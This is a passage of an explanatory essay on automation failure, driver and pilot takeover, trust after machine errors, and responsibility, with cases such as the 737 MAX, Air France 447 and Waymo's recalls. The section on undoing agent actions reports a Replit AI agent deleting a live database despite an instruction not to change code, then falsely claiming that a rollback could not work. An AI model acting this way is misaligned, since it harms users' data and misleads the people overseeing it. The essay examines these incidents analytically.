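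*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines the warning time a driver needs as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the 100 papers it reviews, the recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these recommendations left a buffer of 6.00 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Experiments often use seven seconds, but one of the papers found that drivers given that much warning still had a poor grasp of the situation. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

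Some cars give drivers very little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations beyond their limits. The cars warned the driver only about half a second before drifting out of their lanes, which is less than 50 feet of travel at 65 miles per hour. A driver already watching the road might correct the steering, but one relying on the warning almost certainly could not.

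### Training, displays and adaptive automation

Bainbridge's premises describe what happens if nobody addresses the problem, and one way to address it is practice. The faster second takeovers suggest that even one rehearsal helps, although drivers who have just had one surprise may simply be expecting another. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also have to practise solving unfamiliar problems rather than only memorising responses.

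Another reply, made in slides from NASA, is that better displays can reduce the problems that come with more automation by keeping people aware of what the automation is doing. This is a reasonable hope, but the 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display made a difference. It had too few studies to rule one out. Bainbridge also suspected that operators might learn less about a plant if its displays were so clear that they hardly had to think.

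Adaptive automation adjusts what the machine does to the person's workload or condition. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over, using signs such as where the driver is looking and whether the driver's hands are free, and time its warning to match. This would help a driver who is holding a phone, provided the car detects the problem early enough. A car that detects an obstacle six seconds ahead can't give a 12-second warning, even if it correctly predicts that the driver needs one. In other kinds of work, adaptive automation can also confuse people, because they have to keep track of which tasks the machine has taken on.

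None of these methods helps with failures that leave people no time to react. Bainbridge thought the machine had to respond to those automatically and reliably, whatever the expense. If engineers could not achieve this and the consequences of a failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS. If a single sensor indicated, even wrongly, that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

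NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the control column, and would follow a memorised procedure if the problem continued. That procedure uses two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Because of these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", a less serious rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", with less demanding safety requirements. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

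Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but its engineers made the stabiliser move without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In a real flight, the same fault also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the pilots in the air, those in the simulator did not have to work out which of several problems to deal with first, so the test showed little about how long pilots would need to understand a real failure.

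Three crews faced this combination of problems in 2018 and 2019.

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered MCAS several times, then used the cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered MCAS more than 20 times, but not fully at the end | Crashed, killing all 189 people on board |
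| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Apparently used the cutout switches, then turned the motor back on | Crashed, killing all 157 people on board |

Each time the MCAS software pushed the nose of Lion Air 610 down, the pilots could stop it with the switches on their control wheels. But five seconds after they released the switches, it pushed the nose down again because the faulty sensor still gave a high reading. This went on for six minutes.

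The Ethiopian Airlines crew had more information. After the first crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the fault and told pilots to turn off the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The crew discussed the switches and seems to have used them soon after the trouble began, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. About half a minute before impact, they apparently turned the motor back on and briefly raised the nose, but MCAS acted again five seconds later.

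The first Lion Air crew had the same fault and landed safely, which shows that recovery was possible. But Boeing's hazard rating depended on crews routinely responding promptly and correctly, and the NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the captain who landed safely turned the motor back on once to see what would happen, and had to turn it off again. In AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, says the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

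The NTSB wanted manufacturers to test their assumptions about pilots with all the alerts a failure could cause, and to design cockpits that show pilots which action matters most. It relied on preliminary accident reports and did not try to establish the full causes of the crashes. Endsley, a human factors researcher, also told Congress about problems with the cockpit design and the process that produced it.

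### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Unlike the 737 MAX software, which kept acting on a false reading, the autopilot disconnected when it no longer had reliable data, as its designers intended. The crew could still fly the aircraft, but one of the pilots pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and they never recovered control. The plane hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

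Four minutes would have been enough for a crew that understood the problem, because the procedure for unreliable airspeed is fairly simple. The NTSB's report on the 737 MAX compares the two cases and cites the French investigators' conclusion that the crew could not quickly identify the blocked probes or find the right procedure from the series of failure messages. The investigators also pointed to the pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Several of Bainbridge's premises fit this case closely, since the crew had to take over at a difficult moment with little practice and no clear picture of what had gone wrong.

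Disconnecting is therefore a safe response to a fault only if the people taking over can do the job. An autopilot that briefly held the nose angle and engine power steady might have given this crew time to think.

### Loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI to highlight suspicious areas on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI arrived and the three months after, when doctors had become used to its help. The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

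According to HMP Global Learning Network, the plausible range for the fall in the adenoma detection rate was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower once doctors had been exposed to AI. The odds were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger patients, but a change in patients' ages alone is unlikely to explain the fall. If doctors found adenomas in 12% of younger patients and 33% of older ones, the share of older patients would have had to drop from about 78% to 50% to produce the whole decline.

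Other explanations are harder to exclude. The researchers looked back at existing records and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. If the centres became busier in the second period, or their patients differed in ways the records did not capture, detection could have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that the decline was greater in centres that started with higher detection rates, which surprised them. Chance alone could produce this pattern, since a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three.

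"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be odd if they had forgotten within months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out, as some breast-screening readers seem to have done. The difference matters because a careless habit might disappear after a few reminders, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. To find out which it was, researchers could randomly assign doctors to use AI for a year, test everyone without it at intervals, and then measure how quickly the AI group recovered.

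Even a real loss of skill might be acceptable if the machine is nearly always available. Suppose AI raises detection by six percentage points when doctors use it and lowers it by six when they don't. A clinic that uses AI in more than half of its examinations will find more adenomas than before. But it will be less able to cope if the AI fails, and young doctors who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge had the same concern about automated plants, where the operators had learned their jobs before automation and the next generation could not be expected to have their skills.

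### Undoing what an AI agent has done

AI agents can delete files or change thousands of records faster than anyone can follow, so a person often can't stop a mistake in time. But many of these actions are reversible if someone has prepared for it. Software engineers rely mainly on three methods, all older than AI agents:

- A *backup* is a separate copy of the data from an earlier time. If an office makes one every night, a failure can cost it up to a day's work.
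- *Staged changes* limit how much a mistake can damage. An agent works first on a copy of the data, then perhaps on 1% of the real records, and gets access to the rest only after someone has checked the result.
- A *rollback* returns a whole system to an earlier saved state, called a checkpoint. It is quick, but it also removes any good work done since then.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted the app's live database. An article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes the contents as contacts for business executives.

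The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. This was false, as Lemkin later wrote in posts that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes.

Lemkin got the data back, though accounts differ about how. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, while the article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

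If Lemkin had believed the agent's wrong answer, he might have given up on data that he could restore, and that could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of advice about how to repair it, so people need recovery instructions that don't depend on the agent, and they should test them in advance.

Replit responded by automatically separating the databases developers experiment on from the live ones. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most important change, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it by mistake, whereas Lemkin's instruction worked only if the agent followed it. For the same reason, an agent should not be able to delete the backups.

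Many agents work where no company backs up the user's files. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was trying it out. In a case like this, recovery may depend on whether the user had already made a copy.

Backups can also expire before anyone notices the damage. A deleted database is obvious at once, but an agent that puts the wrong address on one record in 100 may go unnoticed for weeks. If a company keeps its backups for 30 days and discovers the errors after 40, every backup will contain some of them. To avoid this, the company has to keep backups for longer or check its records more often.

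Some actions have effects that no backup can reverse. A company can restore a customer list that an agent deletes, but it can't take back one that the agent has emailed to strangers. Saving requests for human approval for such actions makes sense because it limits approval fatigue. A delay can also help. If a bank holds an agent's payments for a day before sending them, a person who notices a mistake that afternoon can still cancel the payment.

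## Should trust return after a failure?

After an office restores the payments that its software wrongly cancelled, it must decide whether to keep using the software. People's first reactions to a failure are a poor guide. Some abandon a machine that is still better than the alternative, and others return to one because of an apology that doesn't affect whether it will fail again.

### How people react to mistakes

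Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known experiments in 2015. The experiments involved forecasts, such as predicting how well business students would do from their application data. Some participants first saw how a statistical model's forecasts turned out, some saw how a person's did, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

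In later experiments, algorithm aversion seemed to be mainly a reaction to seeing errors rather than a general dislike of algorithms. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In 2021 Benedikt Berger, Martin Adam and colleagues found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't yet know. People relied less on the algorithm only after becoming familiar with an adviser that made errors, and evidence that the adviser could learn offset this effect.

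Losing confidence in a machine faster than in a person can be rational. A tired clerk who misreads one form will probably read the next one correctly, whereas a faulty rule in a program will keep causing the same mistake. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had no sign of such a fault. The model was sometimes inaccurate, as any forecaster is, and people who had seen it forecast better than a person had good reason to choose it.

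People may also fail to notice that a machine has improved. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify a dominant colour over 300 trials, with an automated recommendation each time. Trust fell when the recommendations went from 100% reliable to 50%, but it also fell when they went from 50% to 100%. It rose only in a second experiment, where reliability started at 70%. The researchers conclude that people should not start using automation until it is reliable enough.

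It was reasonable for the group whose machine started at 50% reliability to lose some trust, because few people expect a machine to be wrong half the time. Their trust should have recovered later but didn't, possibly because people judge a machine by its whole history. If reliability rose steadily, someone who gave all 300 trials equal weight would have rated the machine 75% reliable at the end, when it was making no mistakes. The same habit would make people too slow to notice that a machine was getting worse.

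Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied what happens when an AI catches a person's mistake. In a simulation of university course planning, 157 people each asked an adviser for a set of courses. For some of them, the adviser first overlooked an invalid choice, then corrected it without help, after running an AI check, or after an alert from an AI monitoring the session automatically. People who saw the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the same adviser again, although they, like everyone else, received a valid schedule. Their trust in the AI did not rise.

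Both reactions are defensible. If the AI catches 90% of advisers' mistakes, an adviser who gets 10% of schedules wrong will still hand out five times as many bad ones as an adviser who gets 2% wrong, so students have good reason to prefer the careful adviser. One catch is also weak evidence that the AI is reliable, since an AI that missed half of all mistakes would still often catch one. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI monitored automatically, but the differences between the arrangements were not statistically significant. With only about 26 people in each of six groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference. If the main result holds in real offices, advisers will have a motive to hide such checks from clients.

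### Apologies, promises and explanations

Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner (2015) tested how a robot could repair trust, using a simulated office evacuation with 319 people. A robot guide made a mistake and later asked people to follow it again. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could each restore trust if the robot gave it when making the later request, but not immediately after the mistake.

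Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made several mistakes and followed each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. Denials worked worst and the other three worked about equally well, but none fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko that also found only partial recovery after a conspicuous error.

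A programmed apology doesn't show that people *should* trust the robot again, because it is the same whether or not anyone has repaired the robot. Trust that returns because of the apology fails Jacovi and colleagues' test, since it would return just as readily if the robot had become worse. A company's promise that a repair has worked is only slightly better evidence, because most companies would make that promise even if the repair had failed.

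Explaining a failure can help people decide whether to trust a machine again, but it can also mislead them. In experiments published by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in 2003, people who saw an automated aid make errors came to distrust even a reliable aid, unless they learned why it might err. Knowing the reason made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when it did not deserve it. An explanation deserves more weight if somebody can test it, for instance by replaying the failure with the supposed cause removed.

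### How much one failure should count

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation for clean records extends to records that contain failures. If all failure rates are equally likely at the start, and a system then fails k times in n decisions, the chance that it will fail on the next decision is:

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that a system's next decision will fail is (failures + 1) / (decisions + 2). For a system with ten failures in 10,000 decisions, this is 0.11%, and one more failure raises it only to 0.12%. For a new system that has made ten decisions without a failure, one failure raises it from 8% to 15%.

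The formula assumes that every decision carries the same risk, so it doesn't account for a fault that affects only one kind of case. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a car's new software has a fault that makes it pass one stopped school bus in ten, rather than one in 1,000. The car then passes a bus, which is 100 times as likely with the fault, so the odds of a fault rise from 1:99 to 100:99, or about 50%. The chance that the car will pass the next bus rises from 0.2% to about 5%. If it passes that one too, the chance of a fault rises to 99%.

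Suppose a self-driving car fails to stop for a school bus. Millions of miles driven without meeting a school bus don't help show whether the software has a fault in handling them, because those miles are equally likely with and without the fault. A hundred correct stops for school buses, made earlier with the same software, would be strong evidence against a fault. A car with the fault would almost never make all those stops, so the one failure would probably be a rare error of the kind that sound software also makes.

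A failure can also disprove an assumption that the whole safety argument depends on. Suppose a manufacturer expects a sensor to fail on one flight in 100,000 and crews to mishandle one such failure in 1,000. That implies one accident in 100 million flights. If investigators discover after the first accident that crews mishandle one failure in three, the expected rate becomes one in 300,000, even though the sensor is as reliable as before. The first 737 MAX crash similarly cast doubt on Boeing's assumption about how crews would respond. The plane's earlier safe flights offered little reassurance, because the sensor had worked on nearly all of them.

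### Why a repair partly resets the evidence

A repair, like any other change to a system, makes some of the old evidence about its reliability obsolete. How much evidence still applies depends on what the engineers changed. If they corrected one of a self-driving car's rules about school buses, its record of staying in its lane probably still applies, but its record around school buses doesn't. The repair may also have introduced a fault. A rule that keeps the car still beside a school bus might keep it in the way of an ambulance.

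Suppose there is an 80% chance that a repair to the car's faulty software has cut the share of buses it wrongly passes from one in ten to one in 1,000, and a 20% chance that the repair did nothing. If the car then stops correctly 31 times in a row, the chance that the repair worked rises to 99%. If it instead passes the first bus it meets, that chance falls to 4%. A company whose last repair failed may deserve less initial confidence. If the chance of success starts at 50%, it takes 45 correct stops in a row to reach 99%.

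Trust can sometimes return quickly, because a fleet of thousands of cars might stop for 31 buses in a day. But a partial repair is much harder to recognise. If the repaired cars still pass one bus in 200, they will make 31 correct stops in a row 86% of the time. By the 3/n rule, confirming that they pass fewer than one bus in 1,000 takes 3,000 correct stops in a row after the repair.

### Waymo's school bus recall

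Waymo's school bus problem began with a software update, according to the company's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

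The software features involved had not made Waymo's cars drive around stopped school buses before the August release, so the company's earlier miles were no evidence that the new version was safe around them. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and later traced the first known case to 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company had installed a fix in every affected car by 17 November. The fix prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

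Texas officials wanted Waymo to do more than fix its software after its vehicles illegally passed school buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said in December that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, and refused a request to suspend service in school districts. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, including some after the fix. The district again asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons.

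On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents.

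The later incidents are strong evidence that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished installing the fix, and almost a year has passed since then. To use invented figures, if there were ten incidents in those two months and 18 in the nine school months that followed, nearly two thirds would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from five to two. The true rates are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's summary marks the total number of incidents as confidential, and a rate per school bus would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

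The later incidents may also have had other causes. In the Austin incident of January 2026, the car drove on after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, and changing the software's priorities could not have corrected that error. A parent may not care which part failed, since both failures violated the same contract. But a company that assumes the old fault caused every new violation may repair the wrong thing.

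Waymo has responded, in statements to Reuters and TechCrunch quoted by Bot Mutiny, that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is some evidence of progress, but it is weaker than it sounds because a citation requires somebody to record a violation and an authority to act on it, and most school buses don't run in the summer. Still, if Waymo kept improving its software after November 2025, the cars now on the road may be better than those that caused most of the incidents. The fairest test would use their record since the last relevant change, count violations from the cars' own video, and compare that count with the number of stopped buses they met.

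The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA had not reached a conclusion by mid-November 2026.

People can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same incidents. A passenger who responds by driving instead of taking robotaxis will probably put more people at risk, because Waymo's cars have so few injury crashes. The Austin school district has a narrower concern. Suspending service at the start and end of the school day would reduce the number of Waymos near its buses, but children would be safer only if the human drivers who replaced those Waymos passed fewer buses. Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures.

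### Trusted on city streets but not on freeways

After a failure, people can withdraw or restore trust in a system for some conditions and not others. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent fix, according to a recall letter from NHTSA.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter about the recall that followed, covers 3,871 vehicles and states that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported on 29 July that the rides were resuming.

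Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and public service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

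Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, though California's order applies only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Extending the pause made sense if the cars in all five areas ran the same software, because they would then share any fault in detecting closures.

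Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said there were no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 closure. But three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a repeatable fault, since unrelated rare errors would seldom coincide. The DMV also found that earlier corrective measures had not ended the incursions, and each failed repair is a reason to trust the next one less at first.

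Potter notes that Waymo has cited its low rates of injury and serious crashes in earlier disputes. Those figures come from surface streets, so they are a weak argument against a freeway ban. For the same reason, the freeway incidents do little to undermine Waymo's record on city streets, where its driverless rides continue. But city streets also have roadworks and police cars, so the same fault could cause trouble there, although lower speeds would usually limit the harm.

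The DMV will let Waymo back onto freeways once the company proves that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timetable, and Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. These tests can provide new evidence at less risk to the public, but only if Waymo counts the results properly. If a specialist steers away from a closure that the car was about to enter, the trip should count as a failure of the car even though it ended safely.

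## Who is responsible when machine failure and human error combine?

When a specialist steers a test car away from a closed lane, Waymo only has to record the failure properly. If nobody intervenes and someone gets hurt, people ask who is responsible, and they may mean any of four things.

Responsibility for a task exists before anything goes wrong. In Austin, Waymo was responsible for making its car wait for the school bus, and the remote agent was responsible for answering the car's query correctly. Causal contribution means making a difference to what happened. The car would have waited if the agent had answered correctly, and probably also if the software had given the answer less weight. Blame requires a fault, such as carelessness, and a fair chance to act differently. If the agent's video was too blurred to show the lights, the agent contributed to the violation without deserving blame.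 Legal liability is whatever a statute or a court imposes. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, so Waymo can get a ticket even if nobody there was careless.

Causal contributions don't have to add up to 100%. If either a better answer or better software would have kept the car still, each could have prevented the whole violation. Proving that a person caused an accident therefore doesn't reduce the machine's contribution, although lawyers often argue as if it does.

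### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to foresee its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns can change its own rules in use, so even careful makers and operators can't foresee everything it will do.
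3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible when it does harm in a way they could not foresee.
4. The machine can't bear responsibility either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some harms, including harms for which we would normally expect someone to answer.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes chooses badly. The commander who deploys it doesn't choose its targets. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow adds the moral premise that fighting a war justly requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

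One reply to the third step is that a hospital can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing which patients will be harmed. If it installs a scan reader knowing that it misses three tumours in 100, it can foresee that some patients' tumours will be missed. It is responsible for taking that risk, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for keeping it without knowing whom it will bite. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave Sparrow a similar answer in 2016. They argued that if a weapon is less reliable than it ought to be, the people who approved it are to blame. If it is reliable enough, a particular death may be nobody's fault, as when a well-tested drug harms one patient in a million.

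This only partly closes the gap. Dozens of engineers may each make a reasonable decision and together produce a dangerous system, and perhaps nobody has measured how often it fails. The law can still make a company pay without proof of fault, which compensates victims but doesn't give them anyone to blame. In 2016, John Danaher worried that people who want to see someone punished, but can't find a person who deserves it, may settle for a scapegoat.

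### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system often gets the blame for an accident because they were closest to it, even if they had little control over what the system did. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the crash of Air France 447, after which much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

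In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off when Uber's software was driving, and had recently cut the crew from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

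Vasquez was partly responsible, since watching the road would probably have prevented the death. But Uber had made its last safeguard one person watching for rare events, and Bainbridge had argued decades earlier that even motivated people can't do that for long. Elish's claim allows for some blame for the operator, because it is about how much blame the operator gets compared with how much control they had.

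Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to judge that control in 2018. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises their two conditions. The first, "tracking", is that a system should respond to the relevant human reasons. The second, "tracing", is that people should be able to trace its behaviour to someone who understands their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. An automatic train door that reopens when it touches a child's arm meets the tracking condition with nobody watching. Uber's car failed to respond to a pedestrian even though a person was at the wheel. Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs permission to disagree and enough time to act on that disagreement.

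### A doctor who can't check the advice

In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards declared in 2024 that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, asks whether doctors can meet that standard, and divides checking a language model's answer into three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, then that the model has interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient.

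The first step is easy, but the last can take as long as working out the answer from scratch. The recommendation may be wrong even if every citation is genuine. Ashoo cites a study in which junior clinicians spotted only 15.8% of the false statements in material from GPT-4o.

A doctor in this position is close to being in a moral crumple zone. The doctor largely fails the tracking condition. When a patient has a kidney disease that makes a drug dangerous, the doctor's knowledge of the danger protects the patient only if the doctor notices that the advice doesn't account for it. The doctor does little better on the tracing condition, because the doctor knows who will answer for a mistake but may have no idea when the model tends to make one.

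But doctors have long relied on results they can't check. They trust a blood test without repeating the chemistry because a laboratory has validated the equipment, tests it regularly and answers for its accuracy. Responsibility for AI could be divided in the same way. A doctor could answer for choosing a suitable tool, giving it the right information and noticing when its advice conflicts with the patient's condition, while the developer and the hospital answer for its error rate. The regulators' rule puts the whole burden on the doctor, who, unlike the developer and the hospital, sees too few cases to measure that rate.

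Lawyers disagree about how existing law treats doctors who use AI. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision, and that doctors may eventually face claims for ignoring an accurate AI as well as for following a wrong one. *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* considers an approved "black box" that predicts where in the body a cancer began. A doctor who follows a wrong prediction probably breaches no duty, because the doctor could not have known it was wrong. The patient may then have no claim, although they could have sued a careless human pathologist.

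The European Commission has since dropped one of those proposed directives. The other became a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That should help patients who can show that a product was probably defective, but it may not help someone harmed by a rare error of an otherwise very good system.

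### Whom the public blames

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how people assign blame when medical care injures a patient. In the first study, 299 people, nearly all in the UK, rated the hospital's responsibility. Ratings averaged 5.80 when AI alone was involved, 5.10 when a doctor and AI worked together and 4.67 when a doctor acted alone. The difference between AI alone and a doctor alone is about 0.7 standard deviations.

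The second study, with 602 people, distinguished three ways for doctors and AI to work together, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* explains. In "autonomous" collaboration, the AI does the main task with limited oversight. In "sequential" collaboration, the doctor reviews or builds on the AI's output. In "interactive" collaboration, the doctor combines the AI's input with an independent assessment. The table gives average ratings, and higher numbers mean more blame or a greater likelihood of action.

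| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaining | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

When a doctor reviewed the AI's work afterward (sequential collaboration), ratings of the hospital did not differ significantly from those for AI alone. Only interactive collaboration lowered the ratings for responsibility and complaints to about the level for a doctor alone. For legal action, the rating for interactive collaboration was between those for AI alone and a doctor alone, and did not differ significantly from either.

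These results don't refute Elish, because participants rated the hospital, not the doctor. They do suggest that the public sometimes holds an institution responsible even when a person signed off on the decision. Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,653 people in Germany for *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* and found that they tended to assign some moral responsibility to the AI itself, even though it can't be held accountable.

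Jurors might also treat doctors harshly when the machine was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, warned that a radiologist who misses something AI correctly finds could be worse off than one who misses it without AI. All of these studies used hypothetical cases, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence and deliberate together.

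### Benavides v. Tesla

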